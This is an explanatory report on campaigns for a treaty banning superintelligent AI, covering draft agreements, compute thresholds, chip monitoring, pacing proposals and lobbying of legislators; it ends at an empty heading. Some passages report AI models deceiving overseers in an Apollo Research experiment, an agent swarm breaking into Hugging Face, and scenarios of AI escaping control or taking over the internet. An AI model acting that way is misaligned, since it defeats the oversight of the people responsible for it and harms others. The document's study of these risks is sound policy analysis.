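# Campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI: strategies and results to 2026

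## What the campaigns want banned and how a proposal becomes binding law

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies say it is their goal, and a handful of advocacy groups want governments to ban it by treaty before anyone builds it. The groups argue that developers do not know how to ensure that a system far more capable than humans pursues the goals people intend, so building one could lead to a permanent loss of human control or to extinction. They also argue that a company or country that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue, so they want an agreement that covers every state.

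Experts disagree about the technical half. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that governments allow the nuclear industry nothing close to that level of risk. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The majority gave a smaller chance. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects developers to solve the control problem as they go, has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban.

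### The three groups

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and leads it from London; the group now also works in Washington. It asks for a legal ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence and controls on the capabilities that lead up to it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out its method, which is to write the policies first and then put them to everyone involved in lawmaking, including legislators, ministers, civil servants and journalists. The plan is deliberately simple, and any citizen or organisation may carry it out independently in their own country.

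Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023 as a volunteer movement. Chapters followed in other countries, and a sister organisation, PauseAI US, runs its own campaign in America. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. It campaigns mostly publicly, through demonstrations and letters to representatives.

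The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is by far the oldest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history it did mathematical research on alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human ones. Its leaders eventually concluded that this research would not succeed in time and turned to public argument and policy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later the institute's Technical Governance Team, which includes Scher and his co-authors, published its draft agreement. The agreement would postpone superintelligence until the safety problems are solved, which could take decades.

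### Why the drafts count arithmetic

The groups define superintelligence differently. ControlAI uses the term for systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined". *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written while Miotti was at the AI company Conjecture, sets a lower bar of performance above human level "in most or all domains". Scher and colleagues define it by its potential consequence, as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This last definition is the hardest to test, because the only conclusive proof that a system met it would be the destruction of humanity.

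Inspectors need something they can measure before training begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on what an AI can do, but concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before its developer trains it. They therefore propose limiting compute, the amount of calculation used in training. To train a modern model, computers adjust its billions or trillions of internal numbers, called weights, through a huge number of simple calculations. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP, and can estimate the total in advance. A compute threshold is a legal limit on that total. Under Article II of MIRI's draft, any AI development that breaches the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

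Two of the drafts set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, which was already modest in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with publicly released weights, took about three times as much computation, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold.

A cap on training means little if anyone can train in secret, so the campaigns also need verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the chips. Owners could keep a cluster outside monitored sites only if it were no larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from how long training would take on such a cluster. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where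 monitoring begins under the draft, and two years of continuous running to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

Finding the big sites looks feasible because they draw as much power as a small city and their chips come through a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. But Scher and colleagues say that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

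The bigger weakness is that the threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. By their figures, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so after three years about 4 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research restriction is its most controversial feature and the hardest to police, because work on an alternative kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

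### What the proposals contain

International proposals of this kind have multiplied since 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews them and recommends its own conditional treaty. Four of the proposals matter most to the campaigns.

Miotti's proposed treaty of 2023 has 14 short articles and borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulate those above a lower "Danger Threshold", whose developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they use. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the thresholds. The treaty leaves much of the difficult work for later, since states would only commit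 to negotiate in good faith on the inspection protocol, the enforcement agency and measures against an arms race.

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024, is a plan in three phases and not a treaty text. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions strong enough to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build international bodies to stop those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry, and afterwards develop the science for powerful AI under human control. ControlAI has since condensed the national measures into a short list:

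- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence;
- a prohibition on dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking;
- a duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities;
- a licensing system for advanced development.

Critics have criticised the rule against AIs that improve other AIs. One argued in the online discussion of the plan that the rule would be either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. The reply was that *A Narrow Path* applies the rule only to "found systems", meaning AI that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write by hand. This exempts ordinary software but does little to help AI companies, because they make their models through optimisation.

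PauseAI's treaty proposal is a list of demands without draft articles. It calls for an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have the power to approve large training runs and the deployment of finished models. The proposal would also halt training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, until their safety could be guaranteed. The industry passed that level long ago, so the halt would now apply to every frontier project.

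MIRI's November 2025 draft is the only one of the four with anything close to a full set of working rules, in 15 articles with commentary. Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, initially made up of just the United States and China. The council decides by consensus and can veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. Article IV contains the training limits, which the table compares with Miotti's.

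| Compute used in training | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²¹ FLOP | Developers must show that they follow safety rules | No duty |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Same duty | Developers need prior approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Same duty | Ban on post-training, including any further training of older models |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on development, deployment, transfer, possession and use | Ban on all training runs |

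Both texts set the limit at 10²⁴, but the limits differ slightly because Miotti counts calculations in a 32-bit format and Scher and colleagues mostly count them in a 16-bit one.

Under Articles V to VII, each state would gather every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities within 120 days of entry into force and update its register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing AI services under supervision. Article VIII splits sensitive research into a controlled class and a banned class, and explicitly exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Article X protects whistleblowers and allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after alignment researchers have built a record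 of success over years. They admit that the system creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, but think it creates fewer than the present AI race does.

Other advocates of a halt would set the limit much higher. The essay Keep the Future Human gives the example of a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure. That cap would stop development near the frontier, while MIRI's draft would return it to a scale that companies had already exceeded.

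### What happens to published models

Some developers publish their models' weights as downloadable files. Anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute these open-weight models, and nobody can recall them, according to the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). A company that keeps its weights private can restrict or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. Once the weights are public, it loses that option, and users often remove the safeguards too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the sharing site Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions from which users have deliberately removed every guardrail.

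Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a developer's case for publishing model weights, accepts that release is irreversible but calls safe open models public goods because they spread development and safety work among many people. It would rely on testing and staged release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers that tie openness to demonstrated safety. Open release also creates a problem for the treaty campaigns, because their system relies on monitoring large computing clusters, and people can run many published models on hardware well below any limit that inspectors could enforce.

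The drafts contain surprisingly little about open-weight models, given their importance. Miotti's treaty comes closest to banning them, though it never mentions open weights. Article II obliges states to prohibit the "transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and on a plain reading, publishing such a model is a transfer and keeping a downloaded copy is possession. The treaty makes no exception for older models, so it would also prohibit the dozens that had passed the threshold by 2025. Its example of how to halt the spread of a dangerous model is to end access through an online interface, which would not affect copies on private machines.

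ControlAI's list of measures contains no rule on publishing model weights. But its requirement that developers show in advance that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities might have much the same effect, since developers can hardly give that assurance for a model that anyone can modify. PauseAI's proposal would also cover publication indirectly, because an agency that approves deployments would presumably have to approve the release of weights.

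MIRI's draft has no article against publishing weights. It treats older models leniently because, according to the notes to Article IV, so many are already public that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". States can still prevent large modifications, so the draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP. Article VIII forbids "publishing", but only of banned research. A developer that trained a new model with approval, using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, could post the weights online without violating any of the 15 articles. Anyone could also retrain a published model with less than 10²² FLOP, which is ample for removing safeguards, without telling the authorities.

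Scher and colleagues can accept these gaps only if the halt comes early enough. They concede that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems were not obviously at that point. Their proposal now depends on that judgment also holding for the stronger open-weight models released since.

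### From proposal to enforcement

A text on a website binds nobody. Seven stages separate it from a rule that a company must obey.

| Stage | Who acts | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A campaign group or scholar | A text without legal force |
| Legislators' pledges | Individual members of a parliament | Public support for a campaign statement, with no vote and no change in the law |
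| Bill | A legislator or minister | A text that a parliament can debate, amend, pass or drop |
| Government policy | A president, prime minister or cabinet | An official position that diplomats and officials must follow |
| Negotiation | Diplomats | A text that several governments accept |
| Signature and ratification | Governments, often with their legislatures | First a declared intention, then a binding duty on the state |
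| Enforcement | National agencies, courts and international inspectors | Penalties for companies and consequences for states that cheat |

The order is not fixed. A government can open negotiations without a domestic bill, and a bill can fail after hundreds of legislators have signed a pledge.

Even after ratification, a treaty creates duties between states, while the people who train AI models work for companies. A state usually needs an offence in its own law to fine a company or prosecute its directors. In Britain ministers make treaties and Parliament can delay their ratification, but a treaty does not change private rights and duties until Parliament legislates. In the United States two-thirds of the Senate must consent to a treaty, and many treaties still need a statute before courts will apply them. This process can take years, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United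 States signed it in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing act, which extended the prohibitions to private companies and individuals, in October 1998. Scher and colleagues cite that act as their precedent. Article IX of their draft requires each party to empower a domestic agency and to enact or amend statutes so that it can punish banned research.

A national law can also come before a treaty. ControlAI's strategy is for countries to legislate at home first, so that the accumulating laws create pressure for a treaty. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement". An essay in the online magazine Persuasion urges the United States to follow the same sequence. A legislature can act without waiting for China or any other country, and a government with its own ban can ask others to do the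 same without seeming hypocritical. Countries would need much of the same machinery under a treaty anyway.

An early national law cannot stop the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that even a US–China agreement, without enforcement elsewhere, would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next contender arrived. MIRI therefore starts with the United States and China, and proposes confidence-building steps before any binding limits. In the example in Keep the Future Human, which falls between the two approaches, the American executive would order a pause at once and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they refused to follow.

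The conditions for a treaty to take effect are a political choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Miotti's proposed treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two countries with no AI companies would be enough. MIRI's draft gives 120 days from entry into force for gathering chips, but has no article on signature or ratification to determine when that period starts.

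Enforcement against states is harder still. Treaties generally bind only the countries that join them, but Article XII of MIRI's draft would let members act against anyone building superintelligence, including non-members. They would start with sanctions and use cyber sabotage or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That right applies to armed attacks, and a training run in a data centre does not easily fit that description. Under Article XV, a state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the other parties would still regard it as a lawful target if it resumed development.

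## Asking for a ban, a slowdown or smaller rules

A campaign has to decide how much to ask for before it approaches legislators. By late 2026, people who wanted legal limits on advanced AI were making four different demands.

| Demand | What the law would do | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbid anyone to develop superintelligence | Never, or after decades of safety research |
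| Pause | Stop all training of the most powerful general models | When developers meet stated conditions |
| Pacing | Let training go on, but hold developers back when safety work falls behind | Each time the safety work catches up |
| Incremental rules | Require disclosure, audits and incident reports | Development stays unrestricted |

### The argument for a ban

ControlAI's argument appears most compactly in Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece that the British radio station LBC published in September 2026. The argument has four premises, each open to challenge. Miotti argues that superintelligence itself is the danger, because swarms of autonomous systems could overpower governments, and that slowing its development "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He also argues that only a worldwide ban would remove the threat,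 since a superintelligence built in any country endangers all of them, and that countries would give up little under a ban, because they could keep the other AI that they want for defence, science and economic growth.

Miotti defines superintelligence partly as something "which no human can control". Superintelligence is dangerous under that definition, but it is an open question whether AI that outperforms people at nearly everything must also escape their control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and the best-known advocate of pacing, thinks it need not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk is not a fixed probability and that developers who make the right choices can make it "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it and never explains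 how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. Nobody can settle the question by experiment, because no such AI exists.

Serious harm may also come earlier. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test that went wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Miotti also treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning, but a ban on superintelligence alone would not have prevented it.

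Whether slowing down helps depends on what researchers can do with the time. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because studying that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can examine those failures directly, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If alignment takes decades, as MIRI thinks it may, a year or two changes little and Miotti is close to right. But ControlAI's own plan, *A Narrow Path*, also relies on time, asking for 20 years without superintelligence. Miotti and Amodei both want delay, but they disagree about how long the safety work will take and whether development should continue meanwhile.

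Amodei's view that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" conflicts with the claim that only a worldwide ban will do. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern an American pause that China did not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The other two reasons count against even a ban that every country obeyed, so securing China's compliance would not be enough to persuade Amodei.

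A ban also has to be easier to enforce than the alternatives, and whether it is depends on the type of ban. Inspectors can check a compute limit like the one in MIRI's draft. ControlAI's national proposals would ban the *deliberate* development of superintelligence, and inspectors can't observe a developer's intentions. Without also setting a measurable limit, such a ban would catch only companies that announced their goal or left a record of it. Several do announce it, so the ban would have some effect at first, but they could easily change their wording.

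The premise that a ban leaves other AI alone is the weakest of the four. ControlAI's wider list of measures also forbids automated AI research, which AI companies already depend on, so adopting the list would change how the leading companies work now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. ControlAI has a good reason for going this far, since a law that took effect only after someone had built a superintelligence would come too late. The premise holds for most specialised software, but legislators should not expect the next generation of general-purpose models to go ahead as planned.

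### What the advocates of pacing want

Pacing became a public demand in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter of fewer than 200 words. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone's capacity to understand or control it. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

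The modest request attracted prominent signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes this support to careful drafting. The letter separated preparing to intervene from intervening, avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", and left out the full extent of the danger. People could therefore sign without agreeing on what should happen next, and some of their comments, collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

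Amodei's essay of September 2026 turned the idea into a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-level access to check whether they keep their safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The coordination among companies needs an exemption from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product.

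For China, Amodei proposed a four-level ladder, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The lowest level is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest is a full pause. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, ranks below the full pause. He therefore does not rule out a pause entirely, although in November he called one infeasible and undesirable.

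On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
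- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The law would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei mentions CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, but proposes no specific thresholds. He prefers ability thresholds to compute caps such as MIRI's. Ability thresholds can catch a dangerous model that needed little compute, but the evidence may come only after the model exists. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that American states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

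Anthropic took some of these steps itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to at least January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period, though the shortest period Amodei recommends for the law is 60 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The gap between the two waiting periods supports Amodei's argument that companies need a law, because a company that waits longer than its rivals falls behind.

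Critics who want a ban think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing in the plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the research group AI Futures Project, object to regulating models case by case because regulators do not know how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies could continue as before with official approval. This objection weakens any plan that depends on tests, including the part of ControlAI's plan that requires proof before an AI runs. It does not apply to a ban on all training above a fixed amount of compute.

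Pacing is also hard to verify. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because states could not detect them from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in. The article also describes a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader may pause while the runner-up races to catch up. In the model, this danger falls when the runner-up becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips does not have the same effect. If the model is right, Amodei's plan puts too much weight on export controls and too little on convincing Beijing of the risk.

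Others distrust Amodei because of his position. His company went public in November 2026, between the two essays. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry can restrain itself (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as the model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. The November essay partly answers this by asking for binding law. From the right, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that costly rules would protect established companies from new ones.

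Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, who supports many of the proposals, objected that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October 2026, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He said legislators could test Amodei's sincerity by putting his five principles into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic lobbies for it.

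### PauseAI's conditional pause

PauseAI's demand falls between a ban and pacing, because its halt would end once developers and governments had met its conditions on safety and democratic control. PauseAI therefore has to claim only that nobody can yet show that superintelligence is safe, not that it can never be safe. This claim is easier to defend to a legislator who is unsure how large the risk is.

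PauseAI's conditions distinguish its demand from the most famous call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That pause would have ended whether or not anyone had learned anything. No leading company paused.

PauseAI and Amodei would both hold back models until safety work catches up, but PauseAI would keep training illegal until someone has shown that it is safe, while Amodei would allow it until an agency finds that a model's abilities exceed its safeguards. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the developer would have to stop under PauseAI's rule but could continue under Amodei's. Scholefield, Martin and Barten's conditional treaty is closer to Amodei's rule. Developers could train above a compute threshold under strict audits, and an international network of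 safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

The length of the pause would then depend on what counts as meeting the conditions. PauseAI's proposal refers to guaranteeing safety, but engineers rarely guarantee anything, even about machines they understand much better than neural networks. An agency that took the word literally would extend the pause indefinitely, in effect banning the technology. If it accepted a good set of test results, training might resume within months. Democratic control is even harder to certify. PauseAI can recruit people who disagree about these questions, but governments would have to settle them in a treaty.

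### Starting with smaller rules

Incremental rules let companies build what they like but require them to tell the public or the government what they are doing. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued for this approach in 2025 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Be It Enacted* proposes that large developers publish how they evaluate and reduce the risks of their models. Ordinary liability law would deal with harm after it happened, and states would be unable to pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. Ball argues that people disagree too deeply about what AI is and will become for Congress to settle the larger questions now.

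Another argument for small steps is that nobody yet knows what good rules look like. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to a rough first version of a software product that a company releases and then improves. He argues that research alone might take decades to produce mature standards, and that detailed regulation before then could be badly designed. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

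Anthropic followed this approach for years, supporting transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois because it thought the risks were not clear enough for more precise regulation. By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought such laws were enough, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had shaken the cybersecurity industry. Anthropic's new framework would add outside testing and let the government block or withdraw models. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. These duties would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. MIRI's draft would prohibit training at a tenth of that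 FLOP threshold.

Smaller rules help campaigns that want a ban or a pause. They produce evidence, and Mowshowitz says the risk reports companies already publish often contain alarming or embarrassing admissions. They also create the trained inspectors and reporting channels that a ban or pause would need. The four guardrails the UK prime minister proposed on 30 November are mostly rules of this kind.

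The disadvantage of smaller rules is that companies can satisfy them on paper. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that weak rules can also displace stronger ones, citing the history of facial recognition. When campaigners in the United States called for bans on police use in 2019, several technology companies switched from opposing regulation to supporting mild versions of it. Washington state then passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits instead of a ban. The risk is greatest when a weak federal law forbids states to pass stronger ones. Ball's three-year limit on state legislation would do that in some areas, whereas Amodei's November outline would leave states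 free to go further.

### Whether a large demand helps or harms the smaller ones

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned against "doomerism". He blamed a backlash against AI safety partly on people who sounded quasi-religious and "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". On this view, each demand for a ban makes legislators less willing to listen to anyone who is worried about AI. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls this account false and says Amodei narrows the range of options people will consider by attacking those who speak plainly. Campaigners for a ban hope to widen that range, since audits and licences may look like a moderate compromise once politicians have seriously discussed a prohibition.

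The events of 2026 give some support to each view. The cautious July letter won the support of company leaders who would not have signed a demand for a ban. ControlAI also moderates its requests. Its early UK campaign asked parliamentarians to support binding regulation of the most powerful AI rather than a ban. But moderation has not protected Amodei from the hostility he blames on others. Within three days of his September essay, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax". The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) treats pacing as another form of restriction. It also cites OpenAI's decision in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, to withhold the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too risky to release. GPT-2 now looks harmless, so even a mild warning can damage the credibility of the person who gave it.

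ControlAI also cannot easily take credit for Amodei's shift from transparency laws to pacing within a year. He attributes the change to faster AI-assisted research and the Hugging Face attack, both of which would have happened without any campaign.

Researchers have studied the same question in other movements as "radical flank effects", the influence of a movement's radical wing on support for its moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea in the 1980s. He tracked the income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donors gave more to moderate groups as militant ones became prominent. The whole movement was growing at the time, so his data cannot rule out other causes.

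Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, published as *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside a second group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group was always the same, but people supported it more when the second group was radical, because the contrast made it look more reasonable. Radical tactics such as property destruction produced the effect, but a radical agenda without such tactics did not.

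A field study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) had a similar result. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a week in which Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to support the moderate group. The change was small, and the study had no control group.

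Violence seems to be different. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They found no benefit from armed groups fighting for the same cause at the same time, and some evidence that armed struggle reduced public participation and so the chance of success.

These findings are not very encouraging for ControlAI. Its demand is radical but its methods are meetings and draft bills, and in the experiments tactics mattered rather than demands. PauseAI's demonstrations are closer to the tactics studied, though a typical one is far less disruptive than blocking a motorway. The studies also measured donations, public opinion or the outcome of mass campaigns, while ControlAI needs to persuade a few hundred legislators, who hear its case in person and may react quite differently from survey respondents.

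Even a strong flank effect would help the wrong side from ControlAI's point of view, because the gains in these studies went to the moderates. In the AI debate, the moderates are the advocates of pacing and disclosure, and Miotti thinks a slowdown does nothing to prevent extinction. They also include the companies that a ban would restrict, whereas Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the climate studies, is not an oil company. A campaign for a ban that made Amodei look reasonable could help pass the first strict law on frontier AI, or it could give Anthropic more influence over what that law permits.

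## Briefing legislators one by one and collecting signatures

ControlAI concentrates on legislators because it thinks most of them have never heard the case against superintelligence. Under its Direct Institutional Plan in Britain, where the group began, staff routinely write to legislators they have never met and brief those who agree to a meeting. They then ask these legislators to sign a short statement, publish the signatories' names, and help the most interested ones raise the subject in Parliament.

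The fullest accounts of this work come from Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's dealings with UK parliamentarians. She describes her own campaign and wants others to copy it, but she also reports what went badly.

### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, published in May 2025, García Martínez explains that she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to legislators without any introduction, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. Legislators receive so much mail that a reply often depended on her message being at the top of the inbox at the right moment, so silence was not necessarily a refusal, and she kept writing. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

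She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of ChatGPT. Their offices could rarely help. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and some peers have none.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez opens with a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. She lets the legislator read the list of names, because a legislator has no reason to take a campaigner's word for the risk. Then she explains that developers train a modern AI instead of programming it line by line, and cannot say in detail how it works. She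 cites a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which some leading models deceived their overseers to pursue a goal. She also compares AI with bridges, aircraft and medicines, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them.

The briefing supports regulation much better than it supports a ban, because a legislator could accept everything in it and conclude that Britain needs a licensing system. Dario Amodei, one of the 2023 signatories, thinks the danger is real and still opposes stopping development. García Martínez also cites a YouGov poll, carried out with ControlAI, in which 79% of respondents supported a UK regulator for AI and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

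Some legislators suspect that AI executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that independent scientists give the same warning and that some employees gave up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian felt sure that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. Others think that governments cannot manage something as powerful as superintelligence when they have failed to remove harmful videos from the internet. García Martínez answers that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act before then. That is a good argument for acting early, but it does not show that governments would do better this time.

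García Martínez now mentions the next step earlier in her briefings, after a parliamentarian interrupted one halfway through to ask what they could do about the problem. For most legislators, that step is a signature. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she describes the aim of collecting signatures as building "common knowledge". Legislators who worry about superintelligence in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and a published list of names shows them that colleagues share the worry. Early supporters had no such list, and she found the first ten the hardest to recruit.

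### What ControlAI rejects in ordinary lobbying

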